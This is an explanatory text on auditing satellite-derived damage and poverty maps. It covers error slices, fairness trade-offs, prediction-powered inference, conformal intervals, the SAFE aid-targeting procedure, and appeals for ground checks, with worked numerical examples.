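With $\gamma = 0$, the software groups buildings by appearance alone. With a large $\gamma$, it mostly groups buildings that share a label and a prediction, such as destroyed buildings that the network classified as standing, whether or not they look alike. A useful value of $\gamma$ is somewhere in between.

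The researchers tested Domino on 1,235 slices where they knew a model did badly. It found 36% of them, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. It can also suggest a name for a slice, and it gave the exact name in 35% of cases.

Finding a slice is only useful if a person can work out what it means. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues tested this in *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023) by showing 15 people 40 slices from two slice-discovery methods and asking them to guess where an object-detection model did badly. The methods helped somewhat compared with a simple baseline, but participants still struggled to form hypotheses. The study is weak evidence about damage maps, because it was small and didn't use satellite images. With damage maps, an analyst who sees 20 missed buildings with grey roofs might blame the roofing material when the real cause is the steep slope they all stand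 on.

The software also needs enough known errors to find a pattern. The agency's random sample of 500 unflagged buildings contains only about 20 misses, and with so few, some will share a roof colour or a street by coincidence.

Coincidences become more likely the more groups an auditor checks. Suppose the agency compares 40 districts with the city average and uses a test that wrongly raises an alarm 5% of the time. If all the districts are really the same, the chance of at least one false alarm is

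$$1 - 0.95^{40} \approx 0.87$$

Dividing the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons brings the chance of any false alarm back to at most 5%, but the test then misses more of the real differences. It is usually better to test a suspicious group on new data. Inspectors who visited 50 more unflagged buildings, chosen at random in the settlements, would find about 18 destroyed if the 36% is real, and about two if the settlements are no different from the rest of the city. Reusing the buildings that raised the suspicion would exaggerate the difference.

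Combining several characteristics can leave too few buildings in each group to judge. Five characteristics with three values each divide the 1,000 sampled buildings into 243 groups, with about four buildings per group on average.

### When nobody has recorded the group

Many cities have no official map of their informal settlements, and no image shows a household's caste or religion. For an audit, the agency needs to know only which group each sampled building belongs to. Crews can record at little extra cost whether each building they visit is in an informal settlement. But to correct the map, the agency would need to know the group of every building.

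Aiken and colleagues ran into this problem. Both of their repairs required an urban or rural label for each region. When they predicted the labels from satellite images, neither repair made much difference in most countries. They suggest that predictions of wealth and of urban build-up rely on much the same signals, so the build-up predictions add little to the wealth predictions.

Errors in the group labels also make differences between groups look smaller. Suppose the agency outlines settlements from images, and only 3,000 of the 5,000 unflagged buildings inside the outlines are really in settlements. The audit would find that about 22% of the unflagged buildings inside the outlines were destroyed, instead of 36%, and 2.9% of those outside, instead of 2.1%. It would report a less than eightfold difference when the real one is 17-fold.

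Data on areas may be the only option for groups that crews can't or shouldn't record. Kondmann and Zhu used the share of scheduled-tribe members in each village, which avoids asking any family about its background. But their result is about villages, so it doesn't show whether tribal families do worse than their neighbours in the same village.

### Fairness criteria that conflict

If the agency knows about the settlements and wants the map to treat both parts of the city equally, it might aim for the same user's accuracy, the same producer's accuracy, or the same chance that a standing building is falsely flagged. Kondmann and Zhu note that several appealing criteria like these can be met together only in unrealistic circumstances.

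The conflict follows from counting. Let $p$ be the share of buildings that are destroyed, $U$ the user's accuracy and $P$ the producer's accuracy. The share of standing buildings with a false flag is then

$$F = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-U}{U} \times P$$

If two areas have the same $U$ and $P$ but different rates of destruction, $F$ must also differ unless the map has no false alarms or no correct detections. In the settlements, 2,600 of 6,000 buildings are destroyed, compared with 9,000 of 94,000 elsewhere. Suppose a better network has a $U$ and $P$ of 80% in both areas. It would wrongly flag 15% of the standing buildings in the settlements and 2% of those elsewhere. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a related result for risk scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016).

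Which difference matters most depends on what happens to the people the map flags. A family whose house has collapsed loses a great deal if the map misses it, so a relief agency would probably care most about equal producer's accuracy. Some aid programmes already cap the share of eligible people they leave out. When a map is used to tax swimming pools, the harm comes from false flags.

Matching, as in the Indian study, tests another idea of fairness, that equally poor villages should get the same prediction. A map could pass that test and still miss more poor villages in one group than in another if most of the first group's poor villages were just below the poverty line, where a small error could put them on the wrong side.

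### Livelihoods without a class on the map

An audit by group still uses the map's own classes, which don't cover everything people depend on. Fagan, Schwartz and DeFries, in *The responsible use of global remote-sensing datasets*, give the example of maps that set conservation priorities. To estimate the cost of protecting land, mapmakers often take its current use from a land-cover map and calculate the value of that use from crop yields and world prices. But herding and gathering forest products barely change how land looks from above, so land-cover maps show them only partly at best. These activities also contribute little to world markets, so economic data leave them out.

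Suppose nearby families graze animals on 300 hectares of a 1,000-hectare forest. The map and the people who make the reference labels both correctly label all 1,000 hectares as forest, so the measured accuracy is 100%. The estimated cost of closing the forest to grazing is zero because no crops grow there, so the map may rank it as a cheap place to protect. Fagan and colleagues show a place in Costa Rica that a global map marks as regrowing forest, though intense grazing continues under the trees. They point out that Indigenous and poor rural people are the most likely to depend on such uses, and could lose access to land where they hunt or harvest.

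Some of these gaps come from the limits of satellites, and others from what mapmakers choose to map. Fagan and colleagues note that drylands cover about 40% of the world's land and are home to about a quarter of its people, yet a disproportionate share of global maps deal with dense forest. More reference labels would help only if someone added a class for grazing and asked local people where it happens. The researchers also encourage users to inspect maps of places they know well, and they call for public databases of known errors, like those for drug side effects.

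The earthquake map could have the same kind of gap. It shows each building on the agency's list as destroyed or standing, but the list leaves out tents and sheds that nobody had outlined, where some families lived. These homes can't appear among the 3,600 missed buildings, and no sample drawn from the list will include them. To find them, crews could choose small areas of the city at random and record every dwelling there.

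## Limiting the effect of map errors on decisions

An agency that knows how often its map is wrong still has to decide how to use the map. It can correct the totals and comparisons it draws from the map, give each prediction a range based on past errors, or act only where the map is clear and send people to check the rest.

### Why predictions are pulled towards the average

Maps of poverty and tree height tend to overestimate low values and underestimate high ones. A network trained to minimise squared error does this even if it uses all the relevant information in the images. Suppose four villages have wealth scores of 10, 30, 50 and 70. The first two look identical from above, and so do the last two. The network minimises its error by predicting 20 for each of the first two and 60 for each of the last two. The map then gives the poorest village twice its true score and the richest a score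 10 points too low.

These predictions are calibrated, meaning that the places with a given prediction have that value on average. The errors of a calibrated model are uncorrelated with its predictions, so the variance of the true values $Y$ splits into the variance of the predictions $\hat{Y}$ and the variance of the errors:

$$\text{Var}(Y) = \text{Var}(\hat{Y}) + \text{Var}(Y - \hat{Y})$$

The share of variation that the model accounts for, written $R^2$, is one minus the error variance divided by $\text{Var}(Y)$. Therefore

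$$\text{Var}(\hat{Y}) = R^2 \, \text{Var}(Y)$$

In the four villages, the variances are 400 and 500, so $R^2$ is 0.8. A line fitted to the predictions against the true values also has a slope of $R^2$. With an $R^2$ of 0.75, places with true values 20 points above the mean get predictions that average only 15 points above it.

Real models behave much like this. Pettersson, Jerzak and Daoud (2025), in *Debiasing Machine Learning Predictions for Causal Inference Without Additional Ground Truth Data*, trained networks to predict the wealth of African villages and urban neighbourhoods from satellite images. The networks had an $R^2$ of 0.74 to 0.76, and the slope averaged 0.79.

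The average over all places stays right, but differences between groups shrink. If an aid project raises wealth by 5 points and the slope is 0.79, the map will show a gain of about 4. The gain could look even smaller if families spend it on things that don't show up in satellite images, such as refrigerators. *Planetary Causal Inference* (Sakamoto, Jerzak and Daoud, 2024) found that most studies of cause and effect using satellite data rely on predicted outcomes, so this shrinkage matters for judging whether aid works.

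### Correcting a total with a labelled sample

If the agency can label a random sample, it can measure the map's average error and subtract it. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give the estimate as

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(\tilde{X}_i) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(f(X_i) - Y_i\big)$$

The first term is the average prediction over $N$ places without labels. The second is the average error over $n$ places with labels.

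In the earthquake example, the map flags 10% of the buildings as destroyed. Suppose crews visit a simple random sample of 1,000 buildings and find 20 false alarms and 36 misses. The average error is (20 − 36) / 1,000, or −1.6 percentage points, so the corrected share is 11.6%, or 11,600 destroyed buildings. The 95% interval is about ±1,460 buildings, compared with about ±2,000 if the same visits were used without the map.

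Survey statisticians have long used this formula under the name "difference estimator". Angelopoulos and colleagues acknowledge this and extend the approach to many other quantities, including medians and regression coefficients. The 2024 paper *Regression coefficient estimation from remote sensing maps* applies the approach to mapped data and compares it with using only the map, which may be biased, and with using only the ground data.

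When Angelopoulos and colleagues applied the method to forest loss in the Amazon, they needed 21 labelled parcels of land to establish that forest had been lost, compared with 35 when they used labels alone. An interval based only on the map was narrow but didn't contain the true figure.

A bad map can make the estimate less precise. If the network had flagged 10,000 buildings at random, the interval would widen to about ±2,700, worse than ignoring the map. A refinement called PPI++ avoids this by giving the map a weight $\lambda$ between zero and one:

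$$\hat{\theta}_\lambda = \bar{Y}_{\text{sample}} + \lambda\,\big(\bar{f}_{\text{unlabelled}} - \bar{f}_{\text{sample}}\big)$$

The best weight for the real earthquake map is about 0.76, which narrows the interval to ±1,390. The best weight for the random map is close to zero.

The correction also fails if the same labels were used to train the network, because the network's errors at those places are unusually small. Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, tested this with data on American house prices. They trained a model on 2,000 labels and then reused 1,000 of them for the correction. For three of the four quantities they estimated, intervals that should have contained the true value 90% of the time did so only about half the time. Using separate labels for training and correction brought the rate back to around 90%.

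### Correcting comparisons without new labels

New labels can be expensive. The African wealth data come from the Demographic and Health Surveys, which cost millions of dollars and depended on aid money that the US government has since cut. Pettersson, Jerzak and Daoud therefore wanted the mapmakers to work out a correction once, so that many later studies could use it, an approach they call "one map, many trials".

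Their simpler correction assumes that each prediction equals $kY + m$ plus noise. The mapmakers estimate $k$ and $m$ from places they kept out of training, then reverse the formula:

$$\hat{Y}^{L} = \frac{\hat{Y} - m}{k}$$

Dividing by a $k$ of 0.79 corrects a mapped gain of 4 points to about 5. In a simulation where the model's $R^2$ was about 0.5, this correction raised the slope between estimated and true effects from 0.54 to 1.01.

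The other correction uses Tweedie's formula, a statistical result from the 1950s. It shifts each prediction according to how quickly the density $p$ of predictions rises or falls around it:

$$\tilde{Y} = \frac{\hat{Y} + \sigma^2 \, \frac{d}{d\hat{y}} \log p(\hat{Y})}{k}$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise, which must follow a bell curve with the same spread everywhere. The researchers set $k$ to 1 in their tests. With that value, the printed formula would pull predictions further towards the crowded middle of the range, but the reported results moved outwards. Anyone using the formula should check the sign against places with known values.

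In a test on average wealth by district, the Tweedie correction raised the slope from 0.83 to 0.90 and reduced the average error from 2.67 to 2.39 points. In districts with at least 100 surveyed places, the slope was 0.99.

They then compared places near Chinese and World Bank aid projects with places elsewhere, once using surveyed wealth and once using predicted wealth. This tests whether the predictions lead to the same result as the survey data, but it doesn't measure the effect of the aid, because donors choose where to build.

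| Method | Slope against the survey | Average error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected map | 0.958 | 0.69 |
| Tweedie correction | 0.998 | 0.57 |
| Prediction-powered, 10% fresh labels | 0.981 | 0.73 |

With more fresh labels, the prediction-powered estimate beat the Tweedie correction.

The uncorrected slope of 0.958 shows that the simpler method can overcorrect. Differences between these groups had shrunk by only 4%, compared with 21% for individual places, probably because differences between whole districts are easier to see from above. Dividing by 0.79 would have raised the slope to about 1.21, exaggerating the differences. Both corrections also assume that the noise is unrelated to the aid. If a project puts new metal roofs on houses without making families richer, the network may overestimate their wealth, and neither correction will remove that error. The researchers warn that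 their methods correct only for shrinkage, not other biases.

### Conformal intervals, step by step

A corrected total does not show how wrong the map may be in one village. Conformal prediction gives each place an interval based on the model's errors on a calibration set, which consists of labelled places not used to train it.

Suppose an agency wants intervals that contain the true wealth score 80% of the time.

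1. It sets aside nine surveyed villages that played no part in training.
2. It calculates how far each prediction was from the survey, ignoring the sign, and sorts the errors: 1, 2, 4, 5, 7, 8, 11, 14 and 20 points.
3. It multiplies the number of villages plus one by 80%, which gives 8, and takes the eighth error, 14.
4. It adds and subtracts 14 from each new prediction. A village with a prediction of 35 gets an interval of 21 to 49.

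This works because the new village's error is equally likely to have any rank from first to tenth if the village is exchangeable with the nine others, meaning that any order of the ten is equally likely. The chance that its error is among the eight smallest is therefore 8 in 10. The result doesn't depend on how the network works or on the shape of the error distribution.

Every interval in this version has the same width, although some places are harder to predict than others. Conformalized quantile regression fixes this by training the network to predict a low and a high value for each place. The agency then measures how far the surveyed score falls outside the predicted range:

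$$s = \max(\text{low} - y,\; y - \text{high})$$

If the range is 20 to 40 and the survey finds 43, $s$ is 3. If the survey finds 30, $s$ is −10. The agency ranks the values of $s$ as before, then moves both ends of every new range outwards by the chosen value, or inwards if that value is negative.

### Why an accurate poverty map has wide intervals

Pettersson, Bailie and colleagues (2026) describe the most detailed test on poverty maps in *Beyond Point Predictions*. They used surveys of about 70,000 neighbourhoods in 38 African countries between roughly 1990 and 2020. The surveys measure wealth from 0, for a household with none of a list of assets such as a car and a flush toilet, to 100, for a household with all of them. The network received a series of satellite images and night-time lights for a square about 6.7 kilometres wide around each neighbourhood. The researchers kept test areas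 far enough from training areas that their images didn't overlap.

The model's $R^2$ was 0.75, near the top of the range of 0.56 to 0.76 in eight earlier studies. Before calibration, its 90% intervals contained the surveyed score only 79.5% of the time. Calibration raised this to 90.0%, but the median interval was 28.7 points wide. Around the average score, an interval that wide runs from 18 to 47 and includes about 40% of all neighbourhoods. Households near 18 have basic floors and few possessions, while those near 47 have televisions and refrigerators.

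A rough calculation shows why the intervals are so wide. If errors follow a bell curve and $\sigma_Y$ is the standard deviation of the true scores, a 90% interval has a width of about

$$2 \times 1.645 \times \sigma_Y \sqrt{1 - R^2}$$

The standard deviation in these surveys is about 19 points, so a model with an $R^2$ of 0.75 has an interval 31 points wide. Narrowing the interval to 10 points would require an $R^2$ of about 0.97. Other models with similar scores on similar data must have similar uncertainty, whether or not their makers report it.

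### Leaving doubtful places undecided

Many programmes only need to know whether a place is below a poverty line. Pettersson and colleagues set the line at 20 points and first classified every neighbourhood by its single best prediction. The map wrongly put 20% of the poor neighbourhoods above the line and 13% of the others below it.

They then had the software label a neighbourhood poor if its whole interval was below the line, not poor if the whole interval was above it, and "indeterminate" otherwise. Ordinary conformal intervals produced very few errors but left two thirds of the neighbourhoods indeterminate. They were wider than this task needs because they allow for errors anywhere on the scale, including errors that don't affect which neighbourhoods fall below a line of 20, such as predicting 60 for one that scores 80.

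The researchers' own method, conformalized thresholding, guards only against errors that put a neighbourhood on the wrong side of the line. Suppose the calibration set includes 99 poor neighbourhoods. The software sorts the lower ends of their predicted ranges from lowest to highest, and the 95th value is 23. It will classify a new neighbourhood as not poor only if its lower end is above 23. By the same argument about ranks, at most 5% of poor neighbourhoods will be misclassified as not poor. A similar calculation with the neighbourhoods above the line sets the rule for classifying one as poor.

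| Method | Poor places put above the line | Other places put below it | Places decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single best prediction | 20.1% | 13.3% | 100% |
| Uncalibrated intervals | 2.7% | 0.4% | 46.5% |
| Ordinary conformal intervals | 0.9% | 0.0% | 34.0% |
| Conformalized thresholding | 5.0% | 5.0% | 69.3% |

Out of 1,000 neighbourhoods, using the single best prediction for each gets 843 right and 157 wrong. Conformalized thresholding gets about 640 right and 50 wrong, and leaves about 310 for someone to visit.

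### Capping wrongful exclusion

The same researchers turned this into a procedure for handing out aid, called SAFE (Screen And Follow up with Error control). An official first sets the largest share of eligible neighbourhoods that may be left out, say 5%. Within that limit, the programme excludes neighbourhoods confidently predicted to be above the poverty line. It pays those confidently predicted to be below the line, without sending anyone to check. Surveyors visit the rest, and the programme pays the ones they find eligible.

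Paying more places without a visit wastes aid on ineligible neighbourhoods, while visiting more places uses up money that could have gone to aid. SAFE tries different settings and picks the one with the highest estimated payment per recipient:

$$\frac{T - c\,N_{\text{survey}}}{N_{\text{aid}}}$$

where $T$ is the budget, $c$ is the cost of surveying one neighbourhood, and $N_{\text{survey}}$ and $N_{\text{aid}}$ are the numbers surveyed and paid.

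To illustrate the trade-off, suppose a country has 1,000 neighbourhoods, 250 of them eligible, and a budget of $100,000, with each survey costing $100. SAFE screens out 450, including 12 eligible ones, pays 200 neighbourhoods directly, and surveys the other 350, finding 88 eligible. The other strategies leave out a random 5% of neighbourhoods so that they also miss about 12 eligible ones.

| Strategy | Surveyed | Paid | Payment per neighbourhood |
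|---|---|---|---|
| Pay everyone | 0 | 950 | $105 |
| Survey everyone | 950 | 238 | $21 |
| SAFE | 350 | 288 | $226 |
| Know eligibility in advance | 0 | 238 | $420 |

Pettersson and colleagues simulated this in 17 African countries, using networks trained only on other countries. They counted the poorest quarter of each country's surveyed neighbourhoods as eligible. On average, SAFE delivered more aid per eligible recipient than every other workable strategy at every exclusion limit from 0 to 30%. Its results came closer to those of perfect knowledge as the limit loosened. The paper plots the gains as curves and doesn't give percentages.

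SAFE's gain depends heavily on the budget and is largest when surveys are expensive compared with the aid itself. The simulations set the budget equal to the cost of surveying every neighbourhood, so the survey-everyone strategy has almost nothing left to hand out. If the invented country had $1 million instead, SAFE would do best to survey all 550 neighbourhoods it hadn't screened out, and each recipient would get about $3,970. Surveying all but a random 5% of neighbourhoods would give each recipient about $3,800, so SAFE's advantage would be only about 4%.

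A 5% limit also means something different under SAFE than in a lottery, which could leave out different places each year. SAFE leaves out poor places that look prosperous from above, and these may be the same ones every time. Like Togo's choice of cantons, SAFE also misses poor families in better-off areas.

### New countries, wrong labels and neglected groups

The guarantees hold only if the calibration places are exchangeable with the places where the agency uses the map. Suppose calibration errors average zero with a standard deviation of 10 points, which gives 90% intervals of about ±16 points. In a new country where the network overestimates wealth by 8 points on average, these intervals would contain the true score only about 79% of the time. In most of the misses, the true score would fall below the interval. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) warns that conformal prediction gives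 no control outside the range of the calibration data.

Pettersson and colleagues apply this caution to their own 2021 map of the whole continent. Its intervals are calibrated on older surveys, and they call these intervals descriptive because nobody has established how often they contain the true value. They recommend a small, recent calibration survey in each region where a programme operates, repeated as conditions change.

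Even within one region, clustered surveys can undermine the average guarantee. *From Machine Learning to Large-Scale EO Products* (2026), a guide to mapmaking, points out that similarity between neighbouring places violates the assumption of exchangeability. Drawing the calibration places at random from the area to be mapped restores the guarantee. Where this isn't possible, *Conformal Prediction for Spatially Dependent Data via Sequential Whitening* (Sen and Saha, 2026) offers a method that models the similarity between places, along with a diagnostic that marks regions where intervals may fail too often. The method's exact guarantee depends on that model being correct.

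Wrong labels can do more damage than a change of country, because the results still look correct. Suppose the earthquake agency clears a building without a visit only if its score is below a cut-off, chosen so that at most 5% of destroyed buildings are cleared. Suppose also that the labels come from the expert who couldn't recognise the 2,700 collapses under intact roofs and labelled buildings like these as standing. The agency would then clear at most 445 of the other 8,900 destroyed buildings, but it could also clear all 2,700. In that case, it would report an exclusion rate of 5% when the true rate was 27%.

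If the labels came from crews, the rule would have to account for the hidden collapses. If those buildings look just like sound ones, the agency would have to visit at least 79% of the buildings that look sound to keep total misses to 580. This would be very expensive, but the agency would learn that it can't identify these collapses from the images. Label errors unrelated to the map are less harmful. Random errors of a few points in surveyed wealth, for example, make the intervals somewhat wider than necessary.

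The guarantees are also averages over everyone. If a tenth of all poor neighbourhoods are fishing villages, SAFE could wrongly exclude 40% of the fishing villages and 1% of the rest, and still meet its 5% limit. *Multi-source conformal prediction* (2026) reports a milder version of this problem with satellite images of land use from around the world. Its sets of possible answers contained the right one 88.6% of the time, close to the 90% target. Coverage was near or above the target in Africa, the Americas and Oceania, but Asia and Europe were harder.

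An agency can calibrate each group separately if it has labels for each. A 5% limit needs at least 19 poor places in the group's calibration data, and with only 19 the cut-off depends entirely on the most misleading one. Pettersson and colleagues suggest calibrating groups separately but leave it to future work.

### Ground checks and appeals

All these methods are designed to tolerate some errors. A right to a ground check gives the people affected a way to get those errors corrected. If a collapsed house is mapped as intact, the household can show it to an inspector without having to explain how a model with 31 million weights got it wrong.

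Suppose the earthquake agency publishes its list and lets any household that isn't on it ask for a visit. If 60% of the 3,600 missed households apply, along with 2% of the households in the 86,400 unflagged standing buildings, crews will make 3,888 extra visits and find 2,160 destroyed buildings, or one for every 1.8 visits. Visiting unflagged buildings at random would find one for every 25. The requested visits raise producer's accuracy from 69% to 88%.

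But some people find it harder to appeal than others. In the earlier example, half of the missed buildings were in informal settlements. If 30% of the missed households there apply and 90% of those elsewhere do, the total is still 2,160 households.

| | Informal settlements | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Producer's accuracy before appeals | 31% | 80% |
| Producer's accuracy after appeals | 52% | 98% |

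Both areas gain, but the gap between them hardly narrows. An appeal process through a phone menu like the one in Togo's cash programme would probably miss many of the people who had already failed to register. The agency could send staff to the settlements to take requests in person, and accept a photograph or a neighbour's statement as grounds for a visit.

People also need to know about a decision to contest it. The owner of a wrongly flagged pool in France gets a letter, but a village that an aid programme screens out may never learn that it was considered. Publishing the list of excluded places, with the reason and a deadline for requesting a visit, would give that village the chance to object. When a map leads to a tax or a penalty, an inspector should check the building before the decision is made, so that nobody has to pay while waiting for a visit. The inspector should also judge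 the building before seeing how the map classified it.

The agency shouldn't add the results of appeals to its random sample. In this example, more than half of the buildings visited after an appeal are destroyed, compared with 4% of all unflagged buildings, because people whose homes have collapsed are much more likely to appeal. Song and colleagues tested this kind of selection by making expensive houses more likely to have labels. Every method they tried gave biased results, including ordinary analysis of the labels alone. To estimate how many destroyed buildings are still missing from the list, the agency would have to visit a random sample of the households that never appealed.
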